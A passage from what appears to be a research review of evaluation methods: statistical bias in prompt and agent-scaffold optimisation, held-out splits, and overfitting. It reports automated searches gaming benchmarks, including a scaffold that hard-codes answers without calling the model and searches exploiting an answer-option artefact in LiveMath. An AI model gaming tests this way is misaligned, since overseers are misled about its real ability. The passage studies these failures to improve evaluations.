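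Even where the third hypothesis failed, the loop's report was misleading. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while the held-out score stayed about the same. Hu and Tang later found 12 TREC questions that appeared word for word in both the held-out set and the pool they drew the other sets from, but removing them hardly changed the results.

A secondary analysis measured how inflation grew in the loops that kept every apparent improvement. The figures are in points, after subtracting the amount by which chance raised or lowered the starting instruction's score on the same items.

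| Selection items | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

With 16 items, more than half of the eventual inflation appeared within three rounds, so an evaluator can't avoid the problem just by stopping early.

With 16 items, the gains from revisions accepted in round one were overstated by an average of 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. But the prediction was much too high on TREC with the small model (5.9 points, when the actual overstatement was 1.9) and much too low on Banking77 (7.0 points, when it was 12.9). Each of those dataset figures is based on four to six accepted revisions.

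With 16 items, later revisions overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model predicts for a fresh set. This is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it. In the exploratory runs, the share of candidates that appeared to improve fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, possibly because luck had inflated the incumbent's score and made it hard to beat. But the share that improved held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points also fell sharply, from 32% to 2.3%, so there may have been few good revisions left.

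### Stricter rules for accepting a revision

If most revisions are harmful, it seems sensible to require more evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang tried several ways to do this. One was a McNemar test, which uses only the items on which two configurations disagree to test whether the new one did better on significantly more of them. Another was the pilot-calibrated rule in the table above, which shrinks each measured gain towards what seems plausible from earlier runs and accepts the best candidate only if its shrunken gain is still positive.

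These rules worked for single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, accepting every apparent improvement lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average. The pilot-calibrated rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a revision in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the revisions it accepted were still harmful.

The advantage disappeared over complete runs. The McNemar test fell furthest behind simple acceptance on TREC, by 7.4 points for the small model and 12.3 points for the larger one. In eight runs with the small model, it accepted two revisions in total, compared with 22 under simple acceptance. On a set of 16 items, a test strict enough to reject lucky revisions will also reject most of the good ones.

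Drawing new selection items every round didn't help either in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. On TREC with 64 items, loops with fresh items accepted twice as many revisions as loops that reused their items, but gained 14.4 points compared with 21.3. Three runs of each are only enough to suggest that reuse can have a protective effect. How far a set can be reused depends on how much information a search gets from each evaluation on it.

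### Stronger models and prompt optimisers

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained 37 to 39 points on TREC when the loop started from a one-sentence instruction, whatever the size of the selection set. Almost all of this gain came from the first rewrite. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from an already competent instruction, which is closer to what an evaluator would have after fixing the obvious problems. They also tested GEPA, the optimiser that Lumer and colleagues used, and MIPROv2, which proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Both started from a one-sentence instruction and used Qwen3.5-4B for the task and a 27-billion-parameter model to write instructions.

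The table gives the gain in points as measured on the selection items and on the 600 held-out items.

| Method and task | Reported, 16 items | Held-out, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Held-out, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Self-revision from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
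| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Each self-revision row is the average of eight runs, and each of the other rows is the average of five. Hu and Tang decided to do the last four self-revision runs after seeing the first four, so those rows are exploratory.

GEPA's real gains were no smaller with 16 items than with 256. For the same number of task runs, the small set let it build up 91 candidates instead of 9, and the extra search seems to have made up for the noisier choices. With 16 items, its reported gain on TREC was still 26.5 points too high, so a small task set can be efficient for search even when it measures the result very poorly. MIPROv2 had almost the same instructions to choose from in both conditions, and the larger set did help it, doubling its real gain on TREC.

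A reported gain can also be wrong because of the starting configuration's score. If that configuration scored below its true level by chance on the selection items, the gain is overstated by the shortfall. In GEPA's TREC result after 1,000 task runs, with 16 items, the winner's score was inflated by 14.1 points, but the reported gain was 19.6 points too high because the starting program had scored below its true level.

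### Correcting the reported gain

The most reliable correction Hu and Tang found was to score the first and the latest instruction on items the loop had never used for selection. With 64 such items, this takes 128 runs, about a tenth of the roughly 1,280 that a 20-round loop with 16 selection items needs.

Without the correction, loops with 16 items overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. The 64 extra items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. The average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so a single corrected estimate could easily be near zero or near twice the true gain. Using 128 items reduced the typical error to 4.4 points.

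The remaining error is sampling noise. If two instructions give different results on 15% of items, the difference between their scores on 64 items has a standard error of about √(0.15/64), or 4.8 points. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 375 items.

Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no extra runs. They shrank each winner's measured lead by the signal share estimated from the loop's own records. This removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The correction was too large on TREC and too small on the other tasks because it can't detect an error that all the candidates share. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) develops a statistical correction for adaptive searches that uses held-out splits.

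In all their experiments, Hu and Tang revised short instructions for tasks with simple right answers, without agents or code. Agents' results vary more from run to run, and the model predicts a larger winner's curse when that extra noise is separate for each candidate.

### Unstable winners and flattering prompts

A small sample also makes it hard to tell which configuration is best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, scored 20 prompts on five random samples of questions, for three models and two benchmarks. For Phi-3-mini on samples of 200 mathematics problems, the rankings from different samples had an average correlation of 0.91, but two samples agreed on the top prompt only 20% of the time. For Mistral 7B on samples of 200 general-knowledge questions, a different prompt ranked first in each of the five samples.

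The two results are compatible because most of the correlation comes from separating bad prompts from good ones. The few prompts at the top are so close together that noise determines their order. Picking the wrong one may therefore do little harm. In the shared MMLU-Pro example, the winner's true accuracy was only 0.4 points below that of the best configuration, so the misleading score was a bigger problem than the choice of configuration.

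Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for variation between samples. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, this did better than choosing by the plain average in six, worse in four and the same in eight, which isn't much support for the method.

Search scores can be poor predictors of held-out scores, even when the held-out differences are large. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts tied at 16 correct out of 24 on the development examples, then differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out ones. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared search scores with held-out scores in 34 cases and found a median correlation of 0.20. The selected prompt was typically 1.7 points better than the average of the prompts compared, a much smaller gain than the search scores would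 suggest.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, found a related pattern when they studied six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort them by meaning. The main leaderboard for these models runs each one with a single prompt per task. They had language models write about 40 sensible prompts for each of 11 datasets and compared the resulting scores with the published ones. Most of the models had published scores above the median for the new prompts. They call this prompt inflation and suggest that developers may report the score from whichever prompt worked best during development.

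However, a developer may score above the median by knowing which wording suits the model rather than by a lucky choice, and that prompt would then do just as well on new data. Some published scores were too low. The three BGE models, which used one general search prompt for everything, scored far below their usual level on tasks such as judging the sentiment of tweets.

The prompts could change the rankings. When one of the models, bge-small, got its best prompts and the others kept their published ones, its average rank improved from 5.6 to 4.2. When the others used their worst prompts, its average rank improved to 1.2. The second comparison is an extreme case, since no developer controls other models' prompts on a public leaderboard, but researchers who compare several models in a paper often do.

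### Telling luck from overfitting

A configuration that won by luck will usually score lower when the evaluator measures it again, even though nothing is wrong with it. An overfitted configuration, like the prompt with the line about backup folders, will keep scoring well on its tuning tasks however often the evaluator reruns them.

In the main experiment by Lumer and colleagues, the reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks. They attribute this apparent overfitting to choosing between candidates on a small set with a noisy automatic judge. With seven candidates and 24 tasks, a gap of this size is quite plausible under the best-of-N formula. The training answers copied into the winning prompt can't explain the gap, since they brought no benefit and the validation tasks covered other topics.

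The two causes are often mixed. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 17 revised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples. The optimiser had used the validation examples both to write prompts and to choose between them, so the 2.7-point difference could come from either.

In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test set, compared with 62.4% for the untouched starting prompt. The test set had only 50 questions, but a 28-point drop is well beyond what noise would explain. *MAGE* attributes the drop to severe overfitting. Confirming that would also require the tuned prompts' scores on the 30 tuning examples, since low scores there too would mean the prompts were simply bad rather than overfitted.

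According to *TextReg* (2026), overfitted prompts tend to get longer and collect narrow instructions that each fit a few examples. Such a prompt may still do well on held-out examples from the same source and fail only on harder or slightly different tasks. An ordinary held-out set may therefore miss this kind of overfitting, even though it can show that a score was inflated by chance.

An evaluator can also measure the luck directly. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train themselves, runs the same evaluation on the trained model and an unchanged copy of the original, to see how much apparent change arises without training. The equivalent for a prompt search would be to run the starting configuration once per candidate and see how far its best score exceeds its average. This captures variation between runs, but not the chance that a different prompt happens to suit these particular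 tasks. *Phantom Gains* also warns that such a baseline is itself an estimate, so measuring it once is not enough.

### More tasks, more runs or fewer candidates

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the noise in a score into prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise, which arises because another sample of questions would have been easier or harder. More tasks reduce both, while more runs per task reduce only prediction noise. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove prediction noise. In Hu and Tang's preregistered study, up to 9.8% of the starting instruction's results on GSM8K changed between runs even though the model always chose its most likely next word.

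Suppose again that ten configurations each have a true accuracy of 40%, that half the variance in their scores comes from prediction noise and half from data noise, and that the same tasks are easy for all ten. They then share all of the data noise, so the correlation between any two scores is 0.5.

| Runs for each configuration | Inflation of the best of ten | Standard error of one configuration's score |
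|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 7.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50 tasks, five runs each | 3.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 250 tasks, one run each | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |

Repeating the 50 tasks five times reduces the winner's curse as much as using 250 different tasks, because these configurations' scores differ only through prediction noise. But the average of the repeated runs still depends on whether the 50 tasks were typical. If the configurations also differ in which tasks they suit, repeated runs don't reduce that part of the winner's curse. New tasks are the better use of a budget when they are available, but repeated runs are a reasonable second choice when tasks are expensive to write, as agent tasks often are.

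Reducing the number of candidates has a weaker effect. Cutting it from 100 to 10 removes 39% of the inflation, and halving the inflation requires cutting to about six. In the equal-configurations case, using four times as many tasks would also halve it. Fewer candidates also mean less real improvement, since in Hu and Tang's model the winner's true lead over the average candidate shrinks in the same proportion as its false lead. An evaluator with good ideas left has little reason not to try them, provided the winner is scored again on tasks that had no part in choosing it. Selection does not inflate that new score, because N is 1 and κ₁ is zero.

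## Do scaffolds tuned on a benchmark keep their gains on new tasks?

Rescoring a winning configuration on new tasks removes the winner's curse, but the score can still drop sharply if the search fitted the configuration to its development tasks. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) warned that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets or none, and that developers were building fragile agents that relied on shortcuts. It also showed that simple methods, such as letting a model retry after its program failed a test, could match far more complicated agents at a lower cost.

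Several teams have since measured how automatically revised scaffolds do on new tasks. The results range from a loss of 9 points to gains of more than 10.

### How a search fits a scaffold to its tasks

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the search method Wang and colleagues tested, starts from a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. It repeats the usual loop of running the development tasks, reading the traces, editing the scaffold and scoring it again, but uses separate agents for the reading and editing. One agent looks for the cause of each failure and writes a report on every task. The other uses the reports to edit the scaffold's prompts, tools, memory or control code. After the last round, the program selects the version that scored highest on the development tasks or on a separate validation set.

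Prompt optimisers follow much the same loop, but a search over code has more room to overfit. Code can store answers or bypass the model altogether, whereas a prompt only changes what the model reads, and the model still has to do the task. Reports on individual tasks increase the risk of overfitting, because the reviser can see which failures it could fix with a rule for that task alone.

### No average gain on 34 Terminal-Bench tasks

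Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They first compared AHE with simpler methods that used the same amount of computation, allowing each method five attempts per task. Parallel sampling ran the original scaffold five times and kept one answer. Sequential refinement also used the original scaffold, but gave the model a summary of its previous attempt. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, with and without access to the benchmark's own tests.

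| Method | Without the tests | With the tests, solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One scaffold revised for all tasks (AHE) | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

This comparison leaves out one possible advantage of a revised scaffold. An evaluator has to draw repeated samples on every new task, but runs the search only once. The search could still be worthwhile if it improved single attempts on new tasks.

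To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 validation tasks to choose a version, and scored it on 34 other tasks. The success rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 54.4% to 53.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, and stayed at 72.1% for GPT-5.4. The average was 63.2% before and after.

They ran each scaffold twice per task, so each model's score comes from 68 runs, and none of the three changes is larger than a single run. A test of this size can only detect large effects. To see how large, pair each run of the revised scaffold with a run of the original on the same task. The difference is 1, 0 or −1, and if a share q of the pairs disagree, its variance is about q when the true effect is small. With n tasks, r runs per task and m models, the average difference has a standard error of

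√(q/(n·r·m)).

A true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level. For 34 tasks and two runs, this gives the following minimum gains.

| Pairs that disagree | One model | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 points | 6 points |
| 20% | 15 points | 9 points |
| 30% | 19 points | 11 points |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if all pairs were independent. But a rule that helps with a task will probably help in both runs and with more than one model.

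When Wang and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, AHE raised single-attempt success by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. The search therefore found little gain that could be lost on new tasks, which weakens their reading of the flat result as a sign of severe overfitting. If 20% of paired outcomes differ, detecting a 2.1-point gain across three models would take about 590 held-out tasks.

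Terminal-Bench may be a poor place to look for better scaffolds, since models already do well on it and a command line with a basic prompt is enough for most of the tasks they can solve. Improving the scaffold gave better results on long games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules the agent has to work out, and it scores agents by how efficiently they act compared with people. On its 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise the scaffold as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames.

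On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, average scores rose from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. In all these experiments, the agent revised its scaffold on the same game it was scored on. The gains therefore show that revision can help an agent adapt to one task, but not that the revised scaffold would work on another.

### Separating overfitting from extra computation

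Ding and colleagues developed a way to divide a scaffold's gain into parts. Let H₀ be the original scaffold, Ĥ the revised one, and S the score on the development tasks. They build two further versions for comparison:

- H₀⁺ is the original scaffold with as much computation per task as the revised one uses. If the revised scaffold calls the model ten times per task, H₀⁺ might run the original ten times and take a majority vote.
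- Ĥ⁻ is the revised scaffold with its detected shortcuts disabled and everything else left in place.

The total gain, S(Ĥ) − S(H₀), is then the sum of

T = S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀),

O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ⁻),

G = S(Ĥ⁻) − S(H₀⁺).

T is the part of the gain that comes from test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each task. O is the part that comes from overfitting, and G is the rest. Suppose a search raises a score from 40% to 80%. If the original scaffold reaches 48% when given as much computation as the revised one, T is 8 points. If the revised scaffold falls to 55% without its shortcuts, O is 25 points, which leaves 7 points for G.

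An AI agent proposes both comparison versions and a person reviews them. This process may miss some shortcuts, so Ding and colleagues treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on improvements that could generalise.

Of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method analyzed this way, 21 had a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%, while neither explained the remaining 32%. These shares vary more when averaged by benchmark.

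| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household jobs in a text-based simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks and is not a general rate of overfitting. Of the 21 gains, 13 came from ALFWorld or LiveMath.

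On CREATE, one revised scaffold called the model 20 times per question instead of once. Gains from extra calls may well carry over to new tasks, but a developer could get much of the benefit without any search by running the original scaffold more often. A fair comparison therefore needs a compute-matched baseline like H₀⁺ as well as a held-out set.

In an extreme case on ALFWorld, a search method called Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the edits, revised a scaffold for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The code grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every development task. It contained a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes, such as taking an object to the fridge if the task was to cool it. It never called the small model, so the perfect score was not evidence of that model's ability.

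A search can also overfit without editing code. SkillOpt revises only a document of written instructions. On the same 4-billion-parameter model, overfitting explained 44% of SkillOpt's gain on ALFWorld and 88% on LiveMath, compared with 93% and 78% for Meta-Harness. The LiveMath shortcut can be written in one sentence, so editing code gave no advantage in exploiting it.

A large remainder does not guarantee that a gain will carry over to new tasks. Two of the scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified had no detected overfitting or test-time scaling, yet did worse than the original scaffold on held-out tasks. They had gained 8.3 and 12.5 percentage points on the 48 development tasks, or four and six tasks. The search picked these scaffolds because they scored well on those tasks, so the remainder also includes some luck.

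### Shortcuts that work on the held-out set too

LiveMath often includes an answer option stating that one of the other options is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 21 of the 35 development questions and is correct every time. All three search methods that Ding and colleagues tested found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code to pick the option automatically, SkillOpt made it the default answer, and AHE added an instruction to choose it.

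The same option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and is always correct there too. With the scaffold that Meta-Harness produced for the smallest model, accuracy was 100% on those 53 questions and 31% on the other 71, a difference that can't be seen from the overall held-out score alone.

If a share a of the tasks contain such an artefact, and the model would otherwise solve a fraction b of them, a perfect shortcut raises the score by

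a(1 − b).

This is true of any set with the same share of affected tasks, whether or not the search used it. A random split will usually put about the same share in each part, so both scores rise together. Score inflation is the difference between the two scores, so it leaves out any rise they share.

Suppose the small model would have solved 31% of the affected LiveMath questions without the shortcut, the same as its accuracy on the others. The shortcut would then add about 41 points on the development set and 30 on the held-out set. An evaluator comparing the two sets would see 11 or 12 points of score inflation, and could easily mistake the other 30 for better mathematical ability.

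In the ALFWorld experiment, Ding and colleagues used development games that covered three types of job in kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms, and deliberately added three more types of job and a bedroom to the held-out games. The controller that never called the model still won 93.3% of the held-out games. Its rules covered situations missing from the development games, possibly because Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the rules, had seen this well-known benchmark in training. Keeping tasks out of a search is a weak test of generalization if the model writing the scaffold has seen those tasks, or similar ones, in training.

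These shortcuts are easier to find by inspecting the scaffold directly. An evaluator can count calls to the model, disable suspicious rules and rerun the tasks, or report scores separately for tasks with and without a suspected artefact.

Choosing the final scaffold by its score on validation tasks helped only some of the time. Ding and colleagues tried this in 16 Meta-Harness searches, showing the reviser only the total validation score. The held-out score was higher than when they chose the best scorer on the development tasks in 10 searches, and lower in six. The average improvement was 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the validation questions contained the same artefact. Noise probably explains some of the failures, since LiveMath had only 18 validation questions and SWE-bench Verified only 24 tasks.

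### Scaffolds that did better on new tasks

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* reports gains on much larger held-out sets. Each model started with a 49-line scaffold and revised it five times, using 60 fresh tasks per round, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The final scaffold then ran on other tasks from the same benchmarks.

| Model | Original scaffold | Revised scaffold | Change, with 95% interval |
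|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, average of three searches | 55.7 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold also ran on five benchmarks not used in the search, and its average score rose by 12.5 points. Most of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching through documents, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original scaffold gave the model everything a command printed, so long outputs exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. The revised scaffold shortened these outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was only 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero.

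In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) revised scaffolds for agents that navigate a simulated environment or handle objects in it. They used half of the episodes for a ten-round search and held out the rest. With a 27-billion-parameter model, held-out success rose from 66.0% to 75.3% in navigation and from 26.4% to 39.4% in manipulation. The higher figures are the best held-out scores from any round, so they partly reflect luck and overstate the gains. In several searches, held-out scores levelled off or fell while scores on the search episodes held steady or kept rising.

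Some behavioural changes that Lee and colleagues measured on held-out episodes are evidence of a real improvement. After a blocked move, the revised navigation agent almost always used its depth-estimation tool, up from about 70% of the time, and the share of valid next actions rose from about 44% to 68%.

*MemoHarness* offers broader but weaker evidence. Its method also retrieves records of similar past tasks when given a new one. On 18 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, it scored 80.6%, compared with 72.2% for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, using the same model. This is a difference of one and a half tasks. MemoHarness also processed 72% more input text, so a compute-matched baseline would have been useful, although most of that text came from a cheap cache and the total cost was lower.

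The scaffold raised Terminal-Bench scores for all six other models tested with it, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. On six other benchmarks, the original model's score with the scaffold rose by 3 to 6 points on three and changed little or not at all on the rest. The published percentages for the three benchmarks that improved are consistent with test sets of 33 or 17 items, in which case each gain would be one more correct item.

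### Repeated tuning as new tasks arrive

Developers often keep revising an agent as new kinds of failure appear. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this process in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using GPT-5.5 and hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Three optimisers each had 200 runs to improve an agent on 12 tasks, then another 200 runs after 10 new tasks were added. One optimiser, RELAI-VCL, belongs to the authors' own company and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

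The published transfer score, measured after the first round, combines the 12 tuned tasks with the 10 new ones. Subtracting the results on the tuned tasks leaves the results on the new tasks, shown in the middle column below.

| Agent | 12 tuned tasks, first round | 10 new tasks, first round | All 22 tasks, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
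| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

Meta-Harness had the smallest gain on the tasks used for tuning but did best on the new ones, although it led RELAI-VCL by only one run out of 20. GEPA improved on the tuning tasks but did worse than the original agent on the new ones. Each score on the new tasks has a standard error of about 11 points, so the scores alone aren't enough to rank the methods.

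The difference is more believable given what each method edited. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, most of them lessons about particular tasks. Meta-Harness improved how the agent detected that a command had finished and how it handled badly formed tool calls, which could matter on almost any command-line task.

In the second round, Meta-Harness's score on the full set of 22 tasks fell from 68.2% to 59.1%, while GEPA and RELAI-VCL improved. All 22 were development tasks by then, so this round shows whether each optimiser could keep fitting a growing set, not whether its new edits would work on new tasks. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that RELAI-VCL's rule against breaking solved tasks filters out narrow shortcuts. That is plausible, but RELAI-VCL could also edit more parts of the agent than the other two optimisers, and the experiment did not test the rule separately.

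### More reliable success or a wider range of tasks

Even a real gain on held-out tasks can mean two different things. The scaffold may help the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, or it may bring new tasks within reach. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first elicitation and the second expansion. (Both count as elicitation in the broader sense of bringing out what a model can do.)

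They distinguish the two by running each task many times. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, its estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen runs are failures. Averaging over tasks gives a score called pass@k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@64 shows how many tasks the system can solve at least once in 64 attempts.

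On 100 held-out questions from LawBench, a legal benchmark, a revised scaffold raised a 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 25 points. But the number of questions the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56. Those 56 included 49 of the original 53 and 7 new ones. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from more reliable success on questions the model could already solve in some attempts with the original scaffold.

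This may be partly because the revised scaffold retrieves relevant examples for each question, while the original drew new examples for every attempt. The original's attempts probably varied more, which helps when only one of 64 has to succeed.

The set of tasks the agent could solve grew more where it could gather information or act. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, which simulates a set of everyday apps, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. On one HotpotQA question, the original scaffold searched for the full question twice and never found the page it needed about a film's producer. The revised scaffold used its second search to follow up what it had learned from the first, and answered correctly in 122 of 128 runs. But across the hard HotpotQA questions, the revised scaffold added at most one question to the number solved within 128 attempts.

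This distinction matters in a safety evaluation. A scaffold that mainly improves the first attempt may add little for an attacker who can try many times and recognise success, but it could greatly help one who has only one chance.

### When gains are likely to carry over

Gains transfer most reliably when the search fixes a fault that also affects the new tasks. Shortening long outputs greatly improved results on BrowseComp-Plus because long outputs had repeatedly caused the original scaffold to fail there. Codex, which engineers had already equipped for long tasks, scored 93% on the same tasks, slightly above the revised scaffold's 90%. A search that starts from a bare scaffold may therefore show large, real gains that a developer with a good scaffold would not see.

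Rules that assume something about the tasks are riskier. The LawBench scaffold chose its prompt partly by the number and length of the possible labels. If there were many short labels, it used a prompt that allowed several answers, which suits legal cases with more than one charge. Kim and colleagues then tried the scaffold on Banking77, which also has many short labels but only one right answer per question. The rule selected the same prompt, and the model sometimes gave two answers. On Banking77 and two other new datasets, the revised scaffold solved 6 to 11 percentage points fewer questions within 64 attempts than the original.

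Such a rule can cause problems even within one benchmark. Lee and colleagues found that stepping sideways after a blocked move helped with basic navigation but sent the agent into nearby obstacles on a longer task.

More varied development tasks should expose some of these rules before the search ends. The five-benchmark search used each of its 300 tasks once. It also limited the number of new lines per round, after trial runs had accumulated rules for individual tasks. It got better results than the search that reused 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, but the models, starting scaffolds and search methods also differed. No experiment here varied only the range of tasks, so the benefit of variety is still a reasonable guess.

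Variety did not prevent GPT-5.6 Luna's 9-point loss. The model added code that deleted older parts of the conversation to save space, which sometimes removed the user's request. Its runs then became longer as it searched for the missing information. Luna treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. The search accepted every revision that ran without crashing and never compared the new scaffold's score with the old one's.

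## How should tasks be divided between tuning and final measurement?

Each task that an evaluator holds out for final measurement leaves one fewer for tuning. This hardly matters on a benchmark with thousands of questions, but Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks. With so few, a small development set makes it hard to tell good revisions from bad ones, and a small held-out set makes the final score imprecise.

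### A three-way split

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended dividing a benchmark's items into three sets that do not overlap:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for revising prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, for the reported score only, once tuning is complete.

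The first two sets together form a development set, and the third is a held-out set. The guide does not reserve a validation set, so an evaluator who wants one has to take it from the tuning set. Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set until they have finished tuning. The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Many benchmarks come without a split. For these, evaluators should make their own and document how they allocated the items.

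The exploratory set can also help detect when a provider is serving a model in a degraded state, which sometimes happens. The guide suggests checking early results against published scores. Five items are enough to reveal a model that fails at everything, but not one whose score has dropped from 80% to 60%.

The percentages are only a rule of thumb. According to a footnote in the guide, the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more, and an evaluator with a very large set of items does not need to use 70–80% of them for tuning. The guide does not cover agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

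The International Network refers readers to the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) elicitation checklist for details of the split. In its summary of the checklist, UK AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, properly handle differences between training and test data, and avoid data leakage, in which information about the test tasks reaches the people or programs doing the tuning.

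The guide's other main source is AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026, described its practices as preliminary and invited comments until the end of March. The draft calls elicitation "performance optimization" and, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), lists it as a principle for designing an evaluation, along with comparability, external validity and cost control.

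### What the split costs on a small benchmark

The table gives the standard error of the held-out score for the recommended shares, assuming a true accuracy of 60%.

| Tasks in the benchmark | 20% held out | Standard error | 30% held out | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 18 | 11.5 points | 27 | 9.4 points |
| 200 | 40 | 7.7 points | 60 | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.5 points | 300 | 2.8 points |
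| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 1,500 | 1.3 points |

Measuring on all 89 tasks would give a standard error of 5.2 points. With 18 held-out tasks, a 95% interval extends about 23 points in each direction, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 37% to 83%.

These errors apply to claims about tasks in general. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on one fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger population of similar questions). If an evaluator only wants to know how many of these 89 tasks a configuration can solve, the choice of tasks adds no error, and only variation between runs remains. People who read a benchmark score usually want to know the generalized accuracy.

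Running each held-out task several times reduces the error a little. If half the variance in a single run comes from the model and half from the choice of tasks, five runs per task lower it from 9.4 points to 7.3 with 27 tasks, and from 11.5 to 8.9 with 18.

An evaluator could instead tune on all 89 tasks and report the score on the same 89. That score is more precise but biased upwards. If the bias is b points, the typical error (root mean square) is roughly

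√(5.2² + b²).

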